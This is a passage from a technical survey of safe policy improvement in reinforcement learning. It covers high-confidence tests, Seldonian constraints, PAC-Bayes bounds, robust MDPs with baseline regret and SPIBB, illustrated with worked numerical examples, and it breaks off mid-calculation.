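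This is wasteful, so Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps the old test data. But the old data then influence the candidates they are used to test, because they determined which policy the company ran next, and the search chose the next candidate using training data from that policy. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small compared with how conservative the exact bound is. However, their proof covers only Daedalus, and Daedalus2 keeps the exact guarantee only until the first change of policy.

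Reusing the data did no visible harm in the experiments. On mountain car, every version of Daedalus2 wrongly accepted a policy less than 0.6% of the time, where δ allowed 5%, and in the grid world no version did so. Repeating the process also led to better policies from the same number of trajectories. After 200 mountain-car trajectories, the single-batch method with the t-test or bootstrap reached a performance of about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Daedalus2's later trajectories came from better policies, so they gave more information about policies that were better still.

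Even when each test is valid, the probability of accepting at least one bad policy accumulates over repeated rounds. The 2015 paper stated that this probability was at most 2δ, however many rounds were run. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to kδ for k rounds. At δ = 0.05, the corrected limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds and so provides no guarantee. He adds that kδ may be too pessimistic, but that nobody had shown whether the smaller value for independent tests, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, applies when the rounds share training data.

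The correction matters a great deal to a company that retests every week, but it weakens the guarantee only moderately. To keep the total error for a year at 5%, each of the 52 tests needs a δ of about 0.001. Because δ enters the exact bound only through a logarithm, the deduction for variance grows by 44% and the deduction for range roughly doubles.

### Constraints chosen by the user

A hospital may care less about average return than about a particular harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the one-candidate test to harms that the user defines. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

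P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the policy or other solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. Setting g(π) = ρ(π_B) − ρ(π) gives the safe policy improvement guarantee with no tolerated shortfall. The user can impose several constraints, each with its own δ, and the algorithm returns a solution only if the candidate passes the test for all of them.

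The user only has to recognise the harm in a trajectory, for instance by scoring the trajectory −1 if the harm occurred and 0 otherwise. She does not need to know how often any policy causes the harm, because the algorithm estimates the candidate policy's average score from the logs, just as it would estimate a return.

In one experiment on type 1 diabetes, the policy calculated how much insulin a simulated patient should inject before a meal. Each trajectory was one day, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more prevalent than under the initial policy. The comparison algorithm chose the policy with the best importance-sampling estimate. Although its reward already included a penalty for low blood sugar, it often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five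 months of data. In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), it needed three to six months.

No failures in 200 trials is good evidence that the true failure rate was below the allowed 5%, since a rate above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one. But the patients were simulated, and the 2019 paper presents the experiment as a proof of principle and warns against deploying its policies as they are. The method also cannot prevent a harm that the user has not defined.

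### Bounds that hold for every policy at once

Holding back four fifths of the data leaves little for the search. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, took the other approach for one-step decisions, where the system makes a single choice for each visitor and sees the result. They cap each importance weight wᵢ at M, so that each logged decision contributes Xᵢ = rᵢ min(M, wᵢ), with rewards between 0 and 1. Their theorem, rewritten in terms of reward, states that with probability at least 1 − δ every policy in the class satisfies

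ρ(π) ≥ X̄ − √( 18 s² Q / n ) − 15 M Q / (n − 1), with Q = ln(10 N / δ)

where X̄ and s² are the mean and variance of the Xᵢ under that policy. N is the covering number, which is roughly how many policies the class contains if we count policies that behave almost identically on the data as one. The analyst can search as much as she likes, because the bound already allows for every policy she might find.

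This freedom makes the guarantee much weaker. With 100,000 logged decisions, M = 10, s = 0.5 and N equal to a million, the theorem subtracts about 0.058 from the estimate. The single-policy bound from the previous section, computed on a test set of 80,000, subtracts about 0.006. If click rates are around 5%, the larger deduction pushes the bound below zero, which makes it useless.

Swaminathan and Joachims therefore use the theorem mainly as a guide to what the search should maximise:

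X̄ − λ s / √n

In counterfactual risk minimisation, the penalty is the standard error of the estimate multiplied by a constant λ, which is chosen on validation data. This penalises uncertainty in the estimate rather than variance in the return. Suppose that two advertisements both have a click rate of 6%, and that the old policy showed one to half the visitors and the other to 1% of them. After 10,000 logged visits, the standard error is 0.34 percentage points for a policy that always shows the common advertisement and 2.4 points for one that always shows the rare one. Outcomes would vary equally among individual visitors under both policies, so a risk-sensitive method would rate them equally. Counterfactual risk minimisation favours the common advertisement because its estimate is more reliable, but the difference in penalty shrinks as the data accumulate.

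The rewards must not be negative. If the analyst instead minimises a loss between 0 and 1, a policy that avoids every logged action has an estimated loss of zero with no variance, so the search would choose a policy that the logs contain no information about.

Their algorithm, POEM, applies this objective to policies whose action probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. They tested it on four datasets in which each item can have several correct labels. An old policy, trained on 5% of the items, assigned labels, and the learner received only the number of wrong labels. The table gives the average number of wrong labels per item on new data, over ten runs.

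| Dataset | Old policy | Importance weighting, no penalty | POEM | Trained on all correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 0.222 |

POEM was significantly better than the unpenalised method on all four datasets, but the difference was large only on TMC. Most of the gain over the old policy came from importance weighting alone. The penalty's effect also depended on the optimiser. On Scene, it reduced errors by 25% with a stochastic optimiser and by 2% without one.

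These results are about average loss, and Swaminathan and Joachims do not report the bound for any policy that POEM found. A company that needs a guarantee would probably do better to run POEM on a training set and test the resulting policy once on held-out data.

The penalty is also awkward to compute on large datasets. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that computing it requires a pass over all the data, and describes a later method that instead estimates the risk from random samples of the logs.

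**PAC-Bayesian bounds** replace the covering number with a charge for how far the new policy has moved. They treat a policy as a probability distribution over fixed decision rules. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior distribution P, and after the search she has a distribution Q. The deduction grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ), summed over the decision rules h

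Suppose there are ten kinds of visitor and two advertisements, so there are 1,024 possible rules, and the old policy chooses at random. Correcting for 1,024 comparisons adds ln 1,024, or 6.9, to the logarithm in the bound. A PAC-Bayes bound instead adds the new policy's KL divergence from a prior, which here is the old policy. The divergence is only 0.37 if the new policy shows A 90% of the time to one kind of visitor and otherwise matches the old one. It is 3.7 if the new policy does this for all ten kinds, and it reaches 6.9 only if the new policy is deterministic. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) gives this as a reason to use PAC-Bayes for learning from logs, since the policy that produced the logs is a natural prior, whereas a covering number adds the same amount for every policy in the class.

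Other work has changed how the estimate treats large weights. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (2024) replaces each weighted reward X with (1/η) ln(1 + ηX), where η is a small constant. With η = 0.01, a value of 2 becomes 1.98 and a value of 100 becomes 69, so large values shrink gradually instead of hitting a cap. The smoothed value never exceeds the original, which keeps the estimate cautious. For learning, the paper uses a variant that is linear in the policy's probabilities, because the PAC-Bayesian proof requires it. The paper claims the tightest known bound for learning from logged one-step decisions. Gouverneur (2025), in *Refined PAC-Bayes Bounds for Offline Bandits*, tightened several earlier PAC-Bayesian bounds by optimising their parameters differently.

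The 2024 learning bound covers a single batch, so a company that receives new logs cannot use it to retrain on everything collected so far. Daedalus2 has a similar problem. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) derives a version that allows new batches to arrive and reuses the old ones. This version is also for one-step decisions, so it does not remove the product of 20 ratios that arises when a policy acts 20 times per visitor.

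### Does a single test throw away good changes?

Petrik and colleagues object that such tests are all-or-nothing, and a small example shows why this matters. Suppose half the retailer's visitors come from the north and half from the south, and the old policy gets a 5% click rate in both. In the north, the old policy shows advertisements A and B equally often, and A gets 6%. In the south, it has shown advertisement C to 1% of visitors, and C's true rate is also 5%. A candidate that always shows A in the north and C in the south would get 5.5% overall. But with 80,000 test visits, the t-test's lower bound would typically be about 4.6%, because so few visitors saw C, and the candidate would fail. A candidate that changed only the north would also get 5.5%, but its bound would be about 5.3%, above the old policy's rate.

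The method allows the search to propose the second, more ambitious candidate. The training set holds only about 100 showings of C, and there is a 23% chance that seven or more of them led to clicks. In that case, the search would predict that the second candidate performs better and also passes the test. It would propose that candidate, the test would usually reject it, and the improvement in the north would be lost too.

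The objection is therefore right about what can happen in practice, though this simple case has an easy remedy. The analyst can name both candidates in advance and test each at δ = 0.025, which keeps the total chance of error within 5%. The bound for the northern change would still be about 5.3%. This works for a handful of candidates, but a problem with thousands of states has far too many possible partial changes to test this way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a candidate can pass due to its gains in the north while making the south worse. A Seldonian constraint for each region would prevent that, but each constraint needs enough data from its own region, and a failure in either one rejects the whole policy.

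## How can a policy trained in an inaccurate simulator be made safe?

Robust control uses a simulator to search over the partial changes that a company could make to its policy, since there are too many to test one at a time. The search uses a bound on the simulator's error in each state.

The simplest simulator is a table of frequencies. If the logs record 1,000 cases where a visitor in one state was shown an advertisement, and in 300 of them the visitor moved next to a particular second state, the simulator gives that transition a probability of 0.3. P̂ denotes the simulator's transition probabilities and P* the true ones. Petrik and colleagues treat the rewards as known, so all the error is in the transitions.

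### From counts to an error bound

Petrik and colleagues measure the error by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If the simulator gives three next states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true values are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. It can never exceed 2. Their error function for state s and action a is

e(s, a) = √( (2 / N(s, a)) · ln( |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

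where N(s, a) is the number of samples of that pair, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distance is within e(s, a) for every pair at once. The factor |S||A| counts the distributions that must all be right. The factor 2^|S| arises because the L1 distance is twice the largest error in the probability of any set of next states, and there are 2^|S| such sets.

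With 10 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 samples per pair, e is about 0.165. This seems small, but errors accumulate over a trajectory. If γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10. An L1 error of 0.165 can then change the expected value of the next state by up to 1.65, or 1.49 after discounting. The same error can recur at every later step, which multiplies its effect by ten, so the simulator can misjudge a policy's performance by about 15. It might overrate the policy it selects by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount. The simulator's optimal policy can therefore fall short of the true optimum by up to

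2γ R_max ‖e‖_∞ / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and ‖e‖_∞ the largest error over all pairs. In the example this comes to about 30, although no policy can lose more than 20. Reducing the bound to 1 would take about 880,000 samples per pair, or 35 million in total.

The bound also gets much worse as the number of states grows. With 1,000 states and 1,000 samples per pair, e is 1.19, more than half the largest possible distance.

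### Planning for the worst model

The error function defines an uncertainty set Ξ, which contains every model ξ whose transition probabilities lie within e(s, a) of the simulator's. A robust MDP scores each policy by its worst performance in that set, and the learner solves

max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of ρ(π, ξ)

where ρ(π, ξ) is the performance of π if ξ is the true model. The problem is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an imaginary opponent then picks the model.

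This game is practical to solve when the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't limit its choice for any other. Iyengar (2005) proved that the main results of dynamic programming still hold in this case. Nilim and El Ghaoui also published on robust MDPs that year. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a looser form of rectangularity, in which the opponent's choices may be linked between actions in the same state but not between states.

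Ordinary dynamic programming computes the value v(s) of each state by repeatedly updating it from the values of the states that can follow. The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) ← maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in Ξ(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

For an L1 set, the inner minimum is easy to find because the opponent simply moves up to e/2 of the probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Suppose the three next states above, with simulated probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, are worth 10, 6 and 0. Their average value is 6.8. With e = 0.2, the opponent moves 0.1 from the first state to the third, and the average falls to 5.8. Repeated updates converge to the robust values because each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

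Without rectangularity, this step-by-step method fails. Suppose the retailer is uncertain only about how patient its visitors are. Impatience might lower returns in one state and raise them in another, so the worst cases for the two states conflict, and the opponent has to weigh them against each other over the whole trajectory. A rectangular set ignores this connection and includes models in which visitors are impatient on one page and patient on the next, whichever is worse for the company. The lower bound is still valid, but it can be far too low. In the 2025 dissertation *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Su warns that rectangular models tend to produce overly conservative policies, with poor returns when the model's errors are minor.

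A robust MDP does not by itself compare anything with the baseline. The standard method adds a test. It solves the robust MDP and adopts the resulting policy π₀ only if

min over ξ of ρ(π₀, ξ) > max over ξ of ρ(π_B, ξ)

If P* is in the set, the true performance of π₀ is at least the left side and the baseline's is at most the right side, so π₀ is better. But the test evaluates π₀ in its worst model and the baseline in its best, even where both depend on the same unknown. The baseline would therefore fail this test against itself unless it performed equally well in every model in the set.

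### Comparing both policies in the same model

Petrik and colleagues instead compare the two policies under one model at a time:

max over π of min over ξ in Ξ of [ ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ) ]

They call this minimising robust baseline regret. "Regret" here means reward lost relative to the baseline, though it usually means relative to the best policy. The baseline scores zero, so the maximum worst-case gain is never negative. If P* is in Ξ, the true gain is at least the worst-case gain, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the baseline. With the L1 error function, P* is in Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ.

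In one of their examples, both policies visit an uncertain state. The model is exact in the starting state, where the best action earns 1 more than the baseline's action. In the next state, both policies take the same action, which either gains or loses 10, and the data do not show which.

| Model | Optimal policy | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | −9 | −10 | 1 |

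The ordinary test compares −9 with +10 and rejects the optimal policy. The joint comparison accepts the policy because it gains 1 in both models. The ordinary test would reject any improvement of 20 or less in the starting state. For the retailer, the uncertain state might be a holiday season with unpredictable sales. Those sales affect the old and new policies alike, so they give the retailer no reason to reject a better advertisement in October.

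The joint comparison also lets the algorithm change the baseline policy in some states and not others, whereas the tests on held-out data could only accept or reject a new policy as a whole. The algorithm can copy the baseline in states where the simulator is inaccurate and still make changes where it is accurate, since even a small gain is enough to justify a change there.

#### Why the best policy may be random

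An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, but minimizing robust baseline regret may require a policy that randomizes between actions. In another example from Petrik and colleagues, the learner chooses between two actions without knowing which of two models is correct.

| | Return in model 1 | Return in model 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
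| First action | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second action | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either action with probability ½ | 2.5 | 1.5 | ½ |

Each action improves on the baseline in one model and only equals it in the other. Choosing between them at random gains ½ on average in both. The best deterministic policy guarantees no improvement here, so no constant factor limits how much guaranteed improvement a company can lose by insisting on a deterministic policy.

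Some organisations will insist on a policy that doesn't randomise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomising hands part of the decision to a random number generator, which may be hard to explain to practitioners in fields such as healthcare. A hospital that objects for this reason may have to give up the guaranteed gain from randomising.

#### How far from optimal?

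A safe policy can still be a poor one. Petrik and colleagues bound its shortfall from the true optimum by the smaller of two quantities. One is the baseline's own shortfall. The other is

2γ R_max / (1 − γ)² · ( ē(π*) + ē(π_B) )

where ē(π) is the average error along the path of policy π, weighted by how often π visits each state, and π* is the truly optimal policy. An error in an action that neither policy takes does not count. Suppose e is 0.05 everywhere along both paths, but one useless action has only ten samples and an error of 1.65. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, this bound is 18, while the bound for the simulator's optimal policy is 297.

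Petrik and colleagues describe the guarantee for the simulator's policy as weaker than their own, which is true when errors are uneven. But if every error is 0.165, the expression above gives 59, twice the 30 for the simulator's policy. Only the safe policy is always guaranteed a shortfall no larger than the baseline's.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Finding the worst model for a single policy is an ordinary decision problem in which an opponent chooses transitions instead of actions. Comparing two policies is harder because the opponent must choose one set of transitions that makes the new policy perform badly and the baseline perform well. Where both policies rely on the same transition, a choice that hurts one may also hurt the other.

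Petrik and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-hard, which means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the problem's size unless P = NP. Even finding the worst model for a fixed pair of policies is NP-hard. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) say in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the 2016 proof worked only under a restriction on the policies. They give a proof without that restriction, which applies even when the uncertainty set is rectangular and no trajectory returns to a state it has left.

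Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a pair of policies. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". The opponent's choices of transitions represent the truth values, with a separate copy for each occurrence of a variable. One policy's trajectory is used to check that every clause has a true term. The other policy picks a variable at random and checks that all its copies agree. The difference in performance reaches 2 only if the opponent can satisfy both checks, and otherwise is at most 2 − 1/n. An algorithm that always found the worst model would therefore solve the puzzle, for which nobody has an efficient method.

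Checking only the extreme models is not enough either. In another example from Engelen and colleagues, both policies begin with the same uncertain step, and γ = ½. The step leads with probability 1 − x to a state worth 2, and with probability x to a state where the first policy returns to the start and the second earns nothing. The first policy is therefore worth (1 − x)/(1 − x/4) and the second 1 − x. An analyst who tried only x = 0 and x = 1 would find the two equal, but if the first policy is the baseline, then at x ≈ 0.54 the baseline is worth 0.54 and the other policy 0.46.

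Engelen and colleagues also identify an easy case. If the two policies share no uncertain transition and the set is rectangular, the opponent can treat them separately, so the worst-case difference is one policy's worst performance minus the other's best. The ordinary test makes the same comparison. The joint comparison can improve on it only when the policies share some uncertainty, which is also when it can be hard to compute.

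### Is the practical approximation still safe?

Petrik and colleagues could solve one special case quickly. If the simulator has no error on the baseline's own actions, the baseline's performance is the same in every model, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. (Their Proposition 7 has "arg min" over policies where it should have "arg max".) They also say that a strongly polynomial algorithm exists for L1 sets, meaning that its number of steps does not depend on the size of the numbers in the problem. Asadi (2026) writes in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* that earlier results established this only for L∞ sets, which limit the largest single difference in probability. Asadi proves bounds for L1 sets.

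Their practical algorithm sets the error to zero on the baseline's actions, even if the true error is not zero, and solves the resulting robust MDP. They argue that the baseline usually produced the logs, so its actions have the most data. They also argue that an error in a transition often affects the baseline and the new policy similarly, so it largely cancels in the difference between their returns.

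Neither reason restores the proof. The reduced uncertainty set contains P* only if the simulator is exact on the baseline's actions, and with finite data it almost never is. Consider a single decision that ends in success or failure, where an L1 error of 0.1 allows each probability of success to be wrong by 0.05:

| Action | Simulated success rate | Range allowed by the error bound | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
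| Baseline | 0.46 | 0.41 to 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Alternative | 0.52 | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.48 |

Both true rates are within their ranges, so the error bound holds. The approximation switches to the alternative because its worst case, 0.47, exceeds the baseline's simulated rate of 0.46. This reduces the true success rate from 0.50 to 0.48. The exact method does not switch, because the baseline's true rate could be as high as 0.51.

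A weaker guarantee still holds, by a short argument from the paper's lemma on how performance changes with the model. Let e_B be the largest error on the baseline's actions. Correcting the simulator on those actions changes any policy's performance by at most γR_max e_B/(1 − γ)². The new policy does at least as well as the baseline before the correction, so afterwards it can be worse by at most twice this amount. In the 10-state example, where returns lie between −10 and 10, a million samples of each baseline action give a possible shortfall of about 0.94. An organisation could state this as its margin ζ, but with 1,000 samples the margin is 30, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the whole range of returns.

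A simpler method with a full safety proof subtracts γR_max e(s, a)/(1 − γ) from each reward and solves the simulator as an ordinary MDP. The resulting policy's performance under the reduced rewards is a lower bound on its true performance, and the company adopts the policy if this bound exceeds the baseline's best case. With e = 0.165, however, the method deducts 1.49 from rewards that never exceed 1, so every action appears to lose money. Petrik and colleagues found this method extremely conservative in their experiments.

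#### The grid experiment

They compared the methods on a small model of customers using a website. Its 36 states form a grid with 12 columns for the stage of the interaction and three rows for the customer's condition, such as overall satisfaction. The reward depends only on the column. A customer normally has to pass through three columns with negative rewards to get from the start to the three best columns. An attempt to move the customer along fails with probability 0.9, 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the row. The baseline was the policy that would be best if the rows did not matter.

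On average over 40 runs, the approximate algorithm improved on the baseline even with few samples, when the other methods did much worse. The simulator's optimal policy sometimes performed far worse than the baseline, especially with little data. With few samples, the approximate algorithm relied on the baseline where the simulator's error was large and changed the action only where the error was small.

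The samples came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, so the baseline's actions had no more data than any others. The first justification for ignoring their errors therefore did not apply, but the algorithm still performed well. However, the guarantee concerns how often the algorithm does worse than the baseline, and the paper plots only average improvements. Several of the 40 runs could have fallen below the baseline even though the average was above zero. Petrik and colleagues also tested the algorithm on energy trading, where it gave the best result in most cases.

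### Smaller uncertainty sets

The joint comparison removes one source of excess caution, but its uncertainty set may still be much too large. The L1 bound protects against every possible error in the transition probabilities, although only errors that lower the policy's value matter.

Suppose there are 1,000 states, 4 actions and 1,000 samples per state-action pair, and values lie between −10 and 10. The L1 bound then allows an error of up to 11.9 in the expected value of the next state. If the values of the next states were fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would limit this error to 1.5, with the same allowance for covering all 4,000 pairs. However, the learner computes those values from the same data, so the inequality does not apply directly.

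**Bayesian uncertainty sets.** Petrik and Russel (2019) argued that an uncertainty set only has to give a valid lower bound on the policy's value and need not be a confidence region for the transition probabilities. Their method starts from a prior distribution over models, updates it with the logged transitions, and uses the result to choose the set's size and position. A company can also include what it already knows, for instance that a visitor can reach only three of the 1,000 states from a given page.

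A Bayesian set gives a different kind of guarantee from the L1 bound. In the L1 bound, δ is a probability over draws of the data, and the bound holds whatever the true model is. In a Bayesian set, δ is a probability over models given the data, so it depends on the prior. If the prior gives zero probability to a rare customer complaint, no amount of data will add models that allow the complaint to the set.

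Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, group this work with percentile optimisation, which looks for the policy with the best performance at, say, the fifth percentile of plausible models. Solving that problem exactly is NP-hard. They also study objectives that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's performance over models, and show that, under mild further conditions, dynamic programming works for only three of them: the worst, the best and the average performance. A percentile or a CVaR over models, which would be a compromise between the average and the worst model, therefore requires another method.

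Even optimizing a policy's average performance over the models is difficult when one unknown model applies throughout. Su's dissertation proposes an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weight given to each model and never lowers the policy's average performance. It stops at a local maximum, which may not be the best policy. A good average over models also does not ensure that the policy beats the baseline in the true model.

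**Non-rectangular sets.** The analyst can also shrink the set by preventing the opponent from choosing the worst case in every state at once, for example by limiting the total error over all states or the number of states in which the simulator can be wrong. This would exclude the model in which visitors are impatient or patient on each page, whichever is worse. But evaluating even one fixed policy is NP-hard for non-rectangular sets in general. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that this hardness result does not apply to sets that limit the total error by an L_p norm, and gives an efficient way to evaluate a policy over them.

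Adding constraints can make the problem hard again, even with rectangular transitions. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy satisfies the constraints of a robust constrained MDP. A hospital could face this problem if it wanted a robust policy with a separate limit on a harmful side effect.

**Factored models.** A company can also use the structure of its states. Suppose ten yes-or-no attributes describe each visitor, giving 1,024 states, and there are four actions. With 1,000 samples of each state-action pair, about 4.1 million in all, the L1 bound is 1.20. If each attribute's next value depends only on the action and two of the attributes, and the attributes change independently given those, the company can instead estimate ten tables of 16 rows, each row using about 256,000 samples. The errors of the ten tables then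 add up to at most 0.09.

*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) learned robust policies from such models, with an overall confidence of 99.99% that the true model was in the set. The exact set is awkward to optimise over because it involves products of probabilities from the separate tables, so the paper compares approximations. The McCormick relaxation, which is tighter than interval arithmetic, needed about half as many samples to reach the same guaranteed performance. These results depend on the company being right about which attributes affect which.

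**Distributionally robust offline learning.** Wang and colleagues build the set of models for their worst-case confidence interval from logged trajectories, without first estimating a simulator. For each state, the set allows any distribution of actions and next states within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed one. This distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. It can treat confusing a visitor who viewed two pages with one who viewed three as a smaller error than confusing her with one who left for good, whereas the L1 distance counts both errors equally. A set of a given size can therefore exclude more of the implausible models.

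They extend the method from evaluating a policy to learning one, with guarantees for finite batches. The analyst can also enlarge the set to allow for a future population that differs from the logged one. Their example is a medicine first tested on young, healthy people and later given to the elderly.

Their set is rectangular between states. If the opponent must instead pick one distribution and keep it throughout, the learning problem can become much harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a case in which evaluating a policy takes polynomial time but finding the best one is NP-hard. In that case, methods that improve a policy in small steps can also get stuck at one that is better than all its neighbours but is not the best overall.

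### When the comparison with the baseline is easy

For one-step decisions, the joint comparison can have a simple exact solution. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) covers logs in which past decisions depended on something unrecorded, such as the salesperson's impression of the customer. The data then only bound the effect of changing an action to an interval, such as −1 to +3 percentage points for one kind of customer. The paper shows that the policy with the best worst-case gain over the baseline keeps the baseline's action whenever this interval contains zero. If the interval for another kind of customer is +1 to +4, the company changes the action for them.

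This is the selective change that Petrik and colleagues wanted, and it takes no difficult computation because the decision for one kind of customer does not affect which customers arrive next. It also requires being completely free to choose a different action for each kind. Unlike sampling error, uncertainty from confounding remains however large the batch becomes, so the policy may permanently keep the baseline's action for some customers. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) also extends its bounds to improvement over a baseline. In its experiment, which used a randomised policy as the comparison, only its estimator remained robust as confounding increased.

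For sequential problems, Engelen and colleagues compute a small portfolio of policies before deployment, each suited to a different part of the uncertainty set. An online rule then tries these policies and chooses between them. The researchers measure the shortfall from the best policy for each model, not from a baseline. In a simulation of data-centre cooling with 330 states and returns of up to 2,080, the largest shortfall they found was 14.3 with one policy, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. The true worst-case shortfalls may be larger, because they tested only 1,000 sampled models.

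The figures also hold only if the company already knows which policy in the portfolio to use. With ten policies, the method had identified the best one in about half the runs after 10,000 trial trajectories, though the policy it recommended by then was nearly as good. The method does not limit losses relative to the baseline during those trials, so it does not give a company the assurance it wanted before deployment.

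Another formulation keeps the baseline but changes the objective. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as finding the best policy in the estimated model that also approximately improves on the baseline in every model in the set. *Deep SPI* (2025), which concerns learned neural simulators, gives a similar formulation that allows a shortfall ζ. This approach favours the largest expected gain among safe policies, whereas robust baseline regret favours the largest guaranteed gain. Checking the condition still requires comparing two policies in every model, so the shielding paper points to a practical alternative that keeps the baseline's action probabilities wherever the logs contain too few examples.

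## Can a policy depart from the baseline only where the data are plentiful?

In safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the analyst counts how often the logs contain each action in each state and sets a threshold, N∧. Wherever an action appears fewer than N∧ times, the new policy must take it exactly as often as the baseline does. The algorithm gives the rest of the probability to whichever well-sampled action looks best in the simulator built from the logs. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline and has nothing to do with resampling the data.)

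Laroche and colleagues designed SPIBB as a tractable substitute for minimising robust baseline regret. The approximate algorithm for that problem ignores the simulator's errors on actions the baseline takes. They point out that if the baseline gives every action some probability, the algorithm ignores all of the simulator's errors and so gives no protection. SPIBB still works in that case and takes hardly longer than ordinary planning in the simulator.

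### One state by hand

Suppose the logs contain 200 visits to one state, in which the retailer can show three advertisements, and the threshold is 20.

| Advertisement | Baseline probability | Times logged | Estimated return | Unconstrained policy | SPIBB policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 118 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.35 | 73 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.05 | 9 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.05 |

Unconstrained learning picks C based on data from nine visitors. SPIBB keeps C's probability at 5% and gives the other 95% to B, the better of the two advertisements with enough data.

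Suppose C is really worth 0.10 and the other two estimates are right. The baseline earns 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.35 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.508. The SPIBB policy earns 0.95 × 0.58 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.556, and the unconstrained policy earns 0.10. SPIBB's gain of 0.048 would be the same whatever C was worth, because both policies show C equally often. But if C is worth 0.90, SPIBB misses most of the available gain.

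With many states, the algorithm repeats this step, a procedure called policy iteration. It starts from the baseline, computes each action's value in the simulator and moves the free probability in every state. It then recomputes the values, since a change in one state changes the values of states that lead to it, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is the best policy in the simulator among those that obey the constraint.

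Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that may take a rare action less often than the baseline, but never more often. If the estimated return from C's nine visitors had been 0.10, this variant would drop C and always show B. That choice would rest on a poor estimate, and no theorem guarantees the variant's safety. It still did better than the original in most experiments, and was safer too. A sensible baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so the actions it rarely takes are often worth dropping.

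### The theorem

With probability at least 1 − δ, the SPIBB policy's true performance is at least the baseline's minus

ζ = ( 4 V_max / (1 − γ) ) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 |S| |A| 2^|S| / δ ) ) − G

where V_max is the largest absolute value a return can have and G is the gain over the baseline that the simulator predicts. The square root is nearly the L1 error bound from the previous section, with the threshold N∧ in place of the actual count. The extra factor of 2 in the logarithm allows for errors in the estimated rewards.

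The new policy still takes rare actions, and the simulator's predictions of their consequences may be badly wrong. The proof therefore rewrites the problem so that the learner never decides whether to take them. Each decision in the rewritten problem is to take one well-sampled action and then follow the baseline through any rare actions until the next free choice. Because the baseline produced the logs, they already contain at least N∧ examples of how each such sequence turns out.

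Let ε be the square root. With high probability, no sequence's estimated outcome is wrong by more than ε, and such errors can change the value of any permitted policy by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The new policy and the baseline are both permitted, so the total error in comparing them is at most twice that. G cannot be negative, because the algorithm could always have returned the baseline.

### Thirty-three million samples per pair

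Take a problem with 25 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, and suppose the company will tolerate a loss of 0.1 V_max. The logarithm comes to 25.6 and 4/(1 − γ) to 80. Leaving G aside, the company needs

80 · √( 51.2 / N∧ ) ≤ 0.1

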